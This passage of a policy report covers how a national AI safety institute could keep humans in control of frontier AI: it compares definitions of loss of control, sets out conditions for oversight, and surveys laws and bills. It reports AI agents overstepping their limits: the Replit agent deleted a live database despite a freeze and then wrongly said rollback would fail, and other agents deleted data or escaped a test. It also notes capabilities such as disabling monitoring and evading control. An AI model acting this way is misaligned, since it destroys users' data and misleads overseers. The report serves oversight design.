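# Keeping humans in control of frontier AI: what a national safety institute might require, how it is tested, and how much risk it removes

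## What loss of control means and what it takes to keep a person in charge

Human control of advanced AI means that people decide what a system may do, can see what it is doing, and can stop it. Control is a particular concern with AI because these systems now carry out long tasks with little supervision, and their makers cannot promise that they will follow instructions. According to the news outlet Rudaw, a United Nations scientific panel found in 2026 that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and that evidence of violations was accumulating.

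Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, to test advanced AI and advise on safety requirements or set them. An institute that wants people to stay in charge has to write down who approves what, who watches the system and who can switch it off. It first needs to define what it is trying to prevent, because experts have used "loss of control" for anything from a disobedient coding assistant to human extinction.

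A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write prose, program, interpret images and answer scientific questions, whereas older AI systems did one job each. Developers train such a model on data rather than writing its behaviour line by line. As a result, they cannot fully predict how it will behave, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that experts from more than 30 countries advised on (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

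An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a company's database. Given a task, the model picks a step, the tools carry it out, and the model reads the result and picks the next step, until the task is finished or something breaks. A chatbot's bad answer usually does no damage until a person acts on it, but an agent's bad step has already happened by the time anyone reads about it. According to Bengio and colleagues, the length of work agents can do unaided has doubled about every seven months since 2019. The UN panel later cited a doubling time of four to seven months for software tasks. Longer tasks tend to involve more steps between human checks.

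Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, often before public release. Outsiders may not know the model exists, and rules that apply only from public release don't cover this earlier use. Inside the company, the model can work most closely with the things that matter for control: the code that trains its successors, the safeguards, and the weights (the numbers that make up a model, which anyone with a copy can use to run it). *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation group Apollo Research, classes AI research and development as a high-stakes setting, alongside the military and critical infrastructure.

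### One deleted database, several definitions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. The project was under a freeze, meaning nothing was supposed to change, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts that the agent deleted the live database anyway, with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then produced a message wrongly stating that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data by hand.

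The main definitions of loss of control disagree on whether Lemkin lost control. A policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) described the term as "poorly defined to date". Besides the definitions from Bengio and colleagues and the Apollo paper, there are two from policy groups. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) gives one for the research organisation RAND, and *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) gives another for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and a 2025 US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also define the term.

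| Source | What loss of control is | Does the deleted database count? |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and getting control back is "extremely costly or impossible" | No |
| Somani and colleagues | Human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results | Probably not |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | A system departs so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes | Only as a warning sign |
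| Stix and colleagues | A spectrum with three degrees: Deviation, Bounded and Strict | Yes, in the lowest degree |
| EU Code of Practice | Humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Yes |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Among other things, a system acts against its instructions or outside its intended scope | Yes |

Bengio and colleagues deliberately exclude the unintended behaviour of present-day systems from their definition of loss of control. Their 2025 edition referred to "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left it unclear whether the definition covered cases where recovery was possible but very expensive. The 2026 wording includes such cases. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the newer wording because it confines emergency planning to catastrophic cases, and bases its categories on whether recovery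 is very expensive or impossible.

The case only partly fits RAND's wording. Oversight did fail to constrain the agent, but losing a customer database that its owner then restores is not a catastrophe, and it is unclear how much "potentially" covers. The Institute for Security and Technology's definition is ambiguous because of the word "or". Lemkin could not prevent the deletion but could reverse it, so the case counts if losing any one of the three abilities is enough, but not if the operator has to lose all three. The institute seems to intend the stricter reading. It classifies the episode as an "indication", meaning documented evidence of a behaviour that might precede loss of control, and describes it as isolated and quickly contained. On its warning scale from 0 to 5, isolated incidents in real use belong to level 2. Level 5 means that control mechanisms have failed and corrective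 measures no longer work.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also see a rudimentary logic of self-preservation in the agent's conduct, partly because it generated more than 4,000 fake user records after the deletion. The evidence does not establish this. The agent's later explanation is generated text and a poor guide to what caused the deletion, and Lemkin allowed that the agent might simply have been unaware of the recovery options.

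Stix and colleagues derived their three degrees of loss of control from 130 works on AI risk. They found 40 scenarios in those works that met at least one of four existing definitions of loss of control, and 12 of the 40 were concrete enough to estimate the harm. They plotted those 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Deviation covers events that do some harm and are fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the standard example.

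The line between Deviation and Bounded is set at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. The authors took the $1 billion threshold for a national-level cyberattack on data from a 2011 US government risk assessment and adjusted it for inflation. The same assessment used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and attacks on physical infrastructure, so a much lower line would have been just as defensible. Because they lacked separate data, the authors also used one cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so the graph does not distinguish a short, violent event from a slow one that nobody can stop. The least costly of the 12 scenarios came to $30 billion, so none of them falls under Deviation, the degree to which the Replit case belongs. The authors say their boundaries are not exact, and the degrees are best treated as vocabulary. They still leave out outcomes in which people permanently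 lose control but survive. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* mentions one, the lasting marginalisation of humanity.

The definition of "loss of control" matters to anyone drafting a protocol because it determines which incidents are reported to an institute. Under a broad definition, every disobedient agent becomes a loss-of-control report, and Stix and colleagues worry about "crying wolf". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines the term as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system. Read literally, that would cover nearly all large models. Under a narrow definition, the institute may hear nothing until the emergency has begun, and Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It is probably sensible to keep "loss of control" for situations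 in which an AI system acts outside anyone's effective control and control is hard or impossible to regain, and to call smaller failures deviations. The institute would still collect reports of both, because they can have the same cause, such as an agent having access that nobody meant it to use.

Bengio and colleagues write that the severe scenarios would require three things: a system capable of undermining control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree sharply about how likely these scenarios are. Human control procedures mainly limit opportunity, which depends on how critical the deployment setting is, what the system can reach and what it has permission to do. Stix and colleagues also recommend starting with opportunity, arguing that nobody yet understands capabilities and propensities well enough to base governance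 on them.

### Oversight is something other than control

Laws and standards often call for "human oversight" without defining it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reviewed the management and AI literature and found writers using "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. The clearest distinction they found concerns company boards, where control is the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight is monitoring what other people do without doing it oneself.

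Their own version also distinguishes control from oversight by timing. Control happens before or during a system's operation and aims to prevent failures, while oversight happens afterwards, or at the policy level, and aims to detect failures, repair them, or give someone a reason to be more careful next time. Some oversight is preventive, such as an alarm for unusual behaviour, but it still depends on control because an alarm prevents nothing unless a person can act on it.

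In the Replit case, the freeze was an instruction rather than a control, because the agent could still write to the live database. Afterwards Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, a planning-only mode, and better rollback. The separation and the planning mode are controls because they put the dangerous action out of the agent's reach. Rollback leaves the failure as likely as before but reduces the damage. Repair after the fact was enough to save Lemkin's data because someone could undo the deletion. Banks treat some fraud the same way, catching it late and reversing the payment. This does not work for harm that nobody can reverse, and Manheim and Homewood conclude that after-the-fact methods cannot by themselves prevent loss of control.

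The distinction between oversight and control is not always sharp. A quality inspector at the end of a production line provides oversight if the system is the machines, but is part of the control if the system is the whole factory. Manheim and Homewood accept that where to draw the distinction is partly a choice for management. But they say anyone who claims that people supervise a system should state the method, the risk it addresses, the conditions it needs to work, and how it can fail.

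### Where the person stands

A human in the loop must approve an action before the system takes it. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene. People further removed from individual actions have authority over whether the system runs at all. They decide whether to deploy it, widen or withdraw its permissions, suspend it, or retire it.

Manheim and Homewood warn that having a human in the loop can give only the appearance of control, even when nothing happens without that person's approval. Some designs include a person only to confirm what the machine has already decided, and nobody expects the person to disagree or has planned for it. Manheim and Homewood think an approval step can work if its designers build it around real judgement and can argue that it does what they intended.

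Putting a human on the loop saves labour, and other industries have long done it with autopilots, medical infusion pumps and industrial robots. These systems also run inside hard limits that engineers set beforehand, such as altitudes and speeds, dose ranges and safety cages, and people still miss things through alert fatigue or miscommunication. Some processes are too fast for a person to monitor, and others are too hard to follow. Manheim and Homewood's example of the second kind is language models changing code in complex software, which is worrying because it is one of the main things agents do. Tests can check the result, but watching the changes achieves little when the software's own developers often cannot tell what a change will affect.

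The power to decide whether a system runs is slow and blunt. It could not have saved Lemkin's database, though it could protect the next one. But the narrow definitions of loss of control depend on whether people keep this power. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that people hold control at several levels, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it higher up. This view resolves much of the disagreement over definitions. Lemkin's instruction to wait for approval failed, and he did not stop the deletion while it ran, yet nothing suggests that he or Replit ever lost the power to switch the agent off. The EU Code counts the case as loss of control because its definition covers whether people can reliably direct a model as well as whether they can shut it down. Bengio and colleagues' definition excludes it because people kept control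 at the higher level.

People can also lose the higher level of control without any machine resisting. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which a system undermines human control, from passive loss, in which people gradually lose control because they rely so heavily on AI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* attributes passive loss to competitive pressure and strong trust in the systems' decisions. A ministry that can no longer do its work without an AI system still has the right to switch it off, but doing so would stop the ministry's work. Chin and colleagues point out more generally that humans can lose control without an AI gaining any.

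### Five conditions for being in charge

To be in charge in any of these positions, a person needs five things: information, understanding, time, authority and a working means to intervene. Manheim and Homewood stress understanding the system, being able to detect failures, having enough time to react and being able to intervene. Chin and colleagues, who borrow from cybernetics and control engineering, describe a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, with enough capacity and reaction time to deal with whatever interferes. Neither account puts much emphasis on authority, but in an organisation, control can depend on whether anyone has to obey the person.

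The person in charge needs a source of information other than the system's own account of itself. Lemkin at first had the agent's word that the data was gone, and he told Fortune that in hindsight he would have challenged it. Manheim and Homewood compare the instruments needed for oversight to a car's speedometer, which is more reliable than the driver's sense of speed. For an agent, the nearest equivalent would be a record of its actions that it cannot edit.

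Someone can have all the information and still not know what it means. For Manheim and Homewood, understanding covers a system's inputs and outputs, how its parts interact, and how it responds when circumstances change. A reviewer who doesn't know that a storage volume holds the customers' records will probably approve a command to delete it.

How much time people have to intervene depends partly on the system and partly on design decisions. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of the software company PocketOS in about nine seconds (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). There was no confirmation step, and nobody watching could have reacted usefully in that time. The hosting company, Railway, later changed the interface the agent had used so that deletions take effect only after a delay, which gives people time to step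 in.

Authority means that a refusal holds. It is missing when the software proceeds regardless, and also when a reviewer is formally allowed to refuse but gets in trouble for it with a manager who has a deadline. Bengio and colleagues expect companies to come under pressure to cut back safeguards that are costly or slow to develop, and a reviewer who often refuses adds both cost and delay. Chin and colleagues come closest to this condition by requiring that whoever is in control can reset goals as well as set them. A person who approved a deployment has to be able to withdraw that approval months later.

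To stay in control, a person needs a working way to intervene and needs to know it exists. Lemkin could have recovered his data all along, but for a while he believed he couldn't. These conditions are harder to meet with more capable systems, because the abilities that Bengio and colleagues associate with loss of control include disabling monitoring, making copies and evading attempts to regain control. A stop command that works on a cooperative system may not work on one that resists being stopped.

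Strength in one condition does not make up for the absence of another. Even a perfect off switch is no use to someone who learns of the problem a week later. Which condition fails first depends largely on the person's role. Reviewers at an approval step are likely to lack understanding or the standing to refuse, while people watching a fast agent are likely to lack time. Directors and regulators, who have the most authority over whether a system runs, are often the last to hear that something is wrong.

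## What a safety institute can require, and of whom

Regulators often learn of problems late because nobody has to report them. An institute's first task is therefore to establish its legal basis (the law or agreement that gives it access to frontier models) and which developers it covers. The rest of a protocol depends on this, because an institute without powers can only recommend an approval step, and a developer can decline to build one.

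Governments use or propose five main routes, which differ in what they let an institute see, demand and refuse.

| Route | What the institute can see | What it can demand | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access agreement | Whatever the developer chooses to share | Nothing | Nothing, though it can warn ministers or publish findings |
| Conditions on government purchasing | Test results and known risks of products on offer to the state | The safety terms in the contract | The purchase, but not release to other customers |
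| Published framework with audits | The developer's safety plan and an auditor's findings | That the developer follow its own plan | Usually nothing, since penalties come afterwards |
| Licensing | Whatever the application has to contain | The standard attached to the licence | Release |
| Examiners inside the company | Models and safeguards while staff are still building them | Access, records and tests | Depends on the powers behind the examiners |

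### Access by agreement, and by contract

The UK AI Security Institute relies on developers to let it test their models. The UK had no AI-specific legislation in January 2026, according to a House of Lords Library briefing. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the government also intended to make the institute a statutory body, but it had not published a bill. The argument for restraint goes back to a 2023 white paper, in which the previous government aimed to respond in proportion to the risk and "avoid stifling innovation".

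In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the UK AI Security Institute. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute was still working closely with developers, including Anthropic, and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the previous week, before its public release (Press Association, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, published by AJ Bell). Both accounts can be true, because under a voluntary agreement one developer can share a model while another withholds its own. Access had resumed by December, when the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported tests on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. But the institute could not have compelled Anthropic to share it, and a developer may be least willing to share a model when it has the most to hide or is in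 the greatest hurry. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had already written to the AI minister on 4 September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI agents had escaped a test and hacked another company (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 the government signed new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which seeks 30 days of government access before release. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or pre-clearance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day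 government access to frontier models*.

That may not be voluntary in practice. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised its testing framework in August but did not publish it. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was describing a "de facto" licensing system. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says the administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria". So the American government seems able to refuse a release, while outsiders cannot check what a developer has to show. Conner lists other unknowns, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK institute's access depends on the American government as well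 as on the developers.

A developer might go along with a voluntary request partly because the government is also a customer. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that companies were pitching safety measures to keep getting federal contracts. The second route is to write safety requirements into those contracts. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American framework for legislation from November, would do this for high-risk military and intelligence work. Contractors would have to test independently before deployment and disclose known risks, the limits of their testing and significant incidents. Those that knowingly concealed serious risks could face penalties.

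A government can often set purchasing rules without new AI legislation. But the rules have little effect on a developer that would rather lose the contract than comply, and they cover only the product the government buys, which may not be the most capable model the company is running.

### Published frameworks, and what an audit can tell anyone

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer commits in advance to test for specified dangerous capabilities and to apply specified safeguards if the results cross a set threshold. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) finds that rules in several jurisdictions are converging on such frameworks.

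California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and follow it. The risks it names include a model evading its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty from 1 January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, though the audits are required only from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

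These laws oblige a company to keep its promises but let it decide what to promise. ARI distinguishes compliance assurance, which checks whether a developer does what its framework commits it to, from adequacy assurance, which checks whether the framework is good enough. A developer could pass a compliance audit every year with a framework that commits it to very little.

The evaluation group METR (2025) released a sample framework for anyone to use, drawn mostly from the EU's Code of Practice and partly from SB 53. But METR warns that it does not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

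Audits are also limited when the developer controls the evidence. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal system of frameworks, transparency reports and annual third-party audits. Khan (2026), in a provision-by-provision markup of the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the developer would write the framework and the report and decide what to redact. The audit would test whether the company followed its framework, not whether the report was complete. Khan proposes that the developer file an unredacted version with a regulator in confidence.

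The lawyer Charlie Bullock has argued that if developers can choose any auditor, auditors have a reason to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. ARI would route fees through a fund run by the regulator, cap the share of an auditor's revenue that can come from one developer, and eventually have the government assign a second auditor for each type of risk. ARI sees no healthy audit market today, and until one exists it would have government staff do all the examining. Khan similarly thinks that with roughly five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. A White House body called the SI Force has already told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Congress has not yet legislated on what those auditors should check.

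The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category based on a model's size and capability. Providers can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice or by other means. The Code lists loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must address. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, a provider has to define risk tiers by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when a model might reach it. The provider also has to set "trigger points" for further evaluations during a model's life, such as reaching a given amount of training compute or giving more users access.

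The AI Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them began in August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission can request documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model and, where necessary, require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. These powers are broader than those of any American state, but the Code's loss-of-control chapter is still hard to enforce because there is no agreed way to measure the risk.

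### Article 14 and the companies that use AI

Article 14 of the AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight, but the Code of Practice falls under a different part of the Act. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, a category based on how a system is used, such as in hiring, credit or critical infrastructure. A frontier model does not count as high-risk merely because it is powerful.

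Where Article 14 applies, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system with a button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

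Together, the two articles cover most of what a person needs to be in charge, including the authority to intervene, but they do not explicitly require that the person has enough time. A company might therefore comply by giving a well-trained employee a working stop button for a process that finishes in nine seconds, which may be too short for the employee to decide whether to press it.

The Act as first published applied Article 14 to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those dates, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. An institute that wants to rely on Article 14 should therefore take the date from the current consolidated text rather than the original.

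Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, deals with agents more directly. It advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can access and do, and to choose when a person must approve an action. The framework is guidance, so the authority cannot refuse anything under it. But unlike most frontier laws, it is addressed to the companies that deploy agents.

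### Licences and resident examiners

China's Interim Measures of August 2023 already require providers of public-facing generative AI that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The criteria include upholding core socialist values, avoiding discrimination and being adequately reliable. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese regulation mainly targets content and security harms and leaves catastrophic risk largely to non-binding documents. In 2025 the government's AI Safety Governance Framework gained a principle to "prevent loss of control". A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI goes further, with "yellow lines" that call for extra oversight and "red lines" that can trigger restrictions on development or release. Both frameworks are voluntary. Chinese regulators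 can therefore refuse a release, which the UK institute cannot do, but they do not yet use that power to address loss of control.

Three serious bills were under discussion in Washington in early December 2026. According to Hashim and colleagues, they share a structure in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up an evaluation regime and the government could block dangerous models.

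Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which advanced models need approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations for verification. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and CAISI could require a company to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". SAFE comes closest to giving an institute what it needs for a human-control protocol.

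The November framework cites precedents for embedded examiners in federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants, and in the Pentagon staff who work inside contractors' factories. It argues that outside researchers usually arrive after something has gone wrong, whereas an examiner on site can review safeguards as engineers build the model. ARI adds that examining a company's practices can catch different failures from testing its models, such as a test that nobody ran rather than a crossed threshold that nobody responded to. Examiners who spend years beside the same engineers may come to share their views, so ARI would rotate the teams and restrict staff from moving between examiner and developer.

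None of this is law. Most of the SAFE Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after passage, which is a long time in AI. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### Who should set the standard, and when government may step in

Nearly everyone in the American debate accepts some federal role. They disagree about who decides what counts as safe enough, and about how much the government must prove before it can stop a model.

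In September 2026, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding, government-set standards. They argued that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models, and that under voluntary transparency companies decide how much to disclose. They also wanted independent evaluations before both internal and external deployment, and freedom for states to go beyond the federal rules. The sponsors of the SAFE Act make a similar case. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell's October plan also calls for mandatory standards and continuous independent testing, according to *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*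 (Stiffler, 2026).

The November framework gives a more practical reason for a common standard. Nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards. AI has no equivalent, so regulators have nothing to base requirements on, examiners have nothing to enforce, and courts struggle to decide who is liable. The framework would give technical, defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to publish hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Six months looks optimistic for loss of control. Biosafety levels rest on long experience with particular pathogens, and nobody has comparable experience of AI systems escaping control. A first version would probably have to rank models by what they can do and what they can access, without estimating the probability of disaster.

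Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would give government a much narrower role. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court. Independent evaluators would check the labs, but *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) found that these evaluators could certify themselves, and that Commerce could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model.

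An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The thresholds also resemble those in California's laws. The White House's behaviour is a better argument for the draft, because a developer whose releases depend on criteria that the public has never seen has good reason to want a written test and a judge. Hashim also reads the draft as the work of a company that a "capricious" executive has targeted, though he thinks it sacrifices safety to the company's interests.

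Critics object that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The court would not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft does not require it to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could set stronger rules. Anthropic has since conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security and with ways of handling containment failures.

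The word "imminent" matters most for loss of control. Testers can often show that a model has a dangerous capability, such as being able to disable its monitoring, but they can rarely show that it is about to use it. An institute with strong evidence of a missing safeguard might therefore still lose in court under an imminence test. A binding standard would let the institute act on the missing safeguard alone, without predicting when harm would occur.

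The two sides are closer on emergencies. ARI would also require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm before a court upheld an emergency order, although its order would take effect before a judge reviewed it. But ARI proposes emergency orders as a last resort in addition to ordinary standards, and Anthropic's draft has no ordinary standards. Their absence seems to be a greater weakness than the court hearing. Judicial review is a reasonable safeguard against an arbitrary government, and it is workable if the institute can also set requirements before an emergency.

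OpenAI's June proposal falls in between. CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block their release, and a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan observes that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to finish evaluations on time.

Federal pre-emption, under which federal law replaces state law, is a separate dispute that can decide whether any rules apply at all. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a patchwork of state laws is costly, confusing and self-defeating, and that a federal statute should replace it. Khan worries that if Congress pre-empts SB 53 before CAISI has working standards and tests, neither will be in place for a time. Opinion in Congress has moved towards her position. A June draft from Trahan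 and Representative Jay Obernolte would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December, none of the three leading bills pre-empted stronger state laws.

### Which developers the rules cover

Most frontier rules are meant for a handful of companies, and legislators identify them by training compute, money or capability.

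Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, while SB 53 and ARI's blueprint set the threshold at 10²⁶. A developer can calculate a model's compute before training starts, so it knows early whether the rules apply. But compute is only a proxy for capability. ARI accepts that more efficient methods may let models below the threshold match today's frontier, and would have the regulator review the threshold on a fixed cycle.

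A revenue threshold, such as the $500 million in the California and New York laws, spares small firms the cost of compliance. It also leaves out a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, even if it has trained a dangerous model. ARI would instead cover any developer that has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because developers spend on training before they have sales, this would cover many of the laboratories that a revenue threshold misses. Any such threshold is difficult for a growing company. Khan compares audit and evaluation duties to a tollbooth that a start-up meets just as it reaches the frontier.

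Capability is closest to what an institute cares about, but it is the hardest to write into law. A developer has to test a model to learn what it can do, so a duty to test cannot depend on the result. Loss of control also has no accepted measurement to put in the statute. ARI wants the regulator to adopt a capability-based definition eventually, with CAISI's help. Until then, it makes sense to use compute or spending to decide who must report and test, and capability to decide which safeguards they need. The EU already does something like this. It uses compute to decide which models its rules cover, and the Code's capability tiers to decide what happens next.

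All these thresholds apply to whoever trains a model. They don't cover a company that builds an agent on somebody else's model and connects it to customers' databases, or the customer who gives the agent its permissions. Purchasing conditions, Article 14 and guidance like Singapore's can apply to some of those companies, but a frontier law alone will not.

The most serious omission is internal deployment, and it results less from the threshold than from the event that starts the obligations. China's Interim Measures apply to services for the public. The American executive order and OpenAI's proposed evaluation are tied to release. The EU's duties apply to models on the market, and recital 97 of the AI Act excludes some purely internal uses. Under any of these, a developer may be able to run its most capable model internally for months before an outside body has a right to examine it. ARI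 writes that there is already evidence of internal models reaching dangerous capability thresholds before the public could use them.

SB 53 requires large developers to cover internal use of their models in their frameworks and to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from it, but gives the state no power to block that use. The SAFE Act would require testing before internal deployment, and ARI's definition of "deployment" includes internal deployment. ARI's threshold also covers a developer as soon as it starts a large enough training run. An institute with that rule would know which companies to ask about a model before anyone inside or outside them had started using it.

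## Deciding which actions and decisions need a person

An institute that can set requirements for developers has to specify which of an AI system's actions need a person's approval. A rule such as "a human approves anything dangerous" is not enough, because someone still has to work out what is dangerous while the system waits.

An AI developer might use an agent to maintain software on its own cluster, the linked computers that train and run its models. The agent updates libraries, repairs failing tests, deletes old files, restarts crashed jobs and prepares new versions of internal services. Most of this work is routine and easy to undo, but the same tools can delete another team's work or weaken the company's security. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes such incidents with the company's own coding agent. In one, the agent misread an instruction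 and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared server. In others, it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster and tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic says that in all three cases the agent was trying to help but went further than the user intended.

### From a feared loss to a requirement

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method that derives specific requirements from a feared outcome. It treats an accident as a failure of control rather than a broken part, because a system can do harm even when every part works as intended. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a generic frontier developer that uses a coding agent internally. The paper does not estimate probabilities, because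 there has never been a catastrophic loss of control to estimate from. It also does not use fault trees, which trace an accident to failed parts and a clear trigger, because people might lose control gradually with no failed part or clear trigger.

The analysis begins with losses, the outcomes that the people responsible will not accept. Carlucci and colleagues list six for a developer, including the loss of proprietary information, revenue, and human control over the company's infrastructure or code. They leave out harm to society because they analyse only the company. An institute has reason to include it, since a stolen model may endanger everyone else as well as cost the developer money.

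A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if circumstances are bad enough. One of the paper's eight hazards is that the agent has more access than its task needs, and the maintenance agent might hold such access for months before anything goes wrong. In other hazards, the agent's work goes into use without an effective independent check, safeguards lag behind the model's abilities, or the agent acts too fast for anyone to notice and intervene. The agent might also influence the tests and monitors that people use to judge it.

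Stating the opposite of a hazard gives a requirement. If the hazard is that an agent has excess access, the requirement is that it has only the permissions its current task needs. The company must also notice and withdraw any excess before the agent uses it, and be able to undo the agent's changes if it notices too late.

The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what. In Carlucci and colleagues' version, a safety and security team oversees the engineers and the agent, the engineers direct the agent, and the agent changes the code. Instructions run down the diagram and feedback runs up. Whoever gives an instruction relies on a mental picture of what is happening below, which may be wrong or out of date.

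An instruction on the diagram is called a control action, and it can be unsafe in four ways. For the maintenance agent, two of the control actions might look like this:

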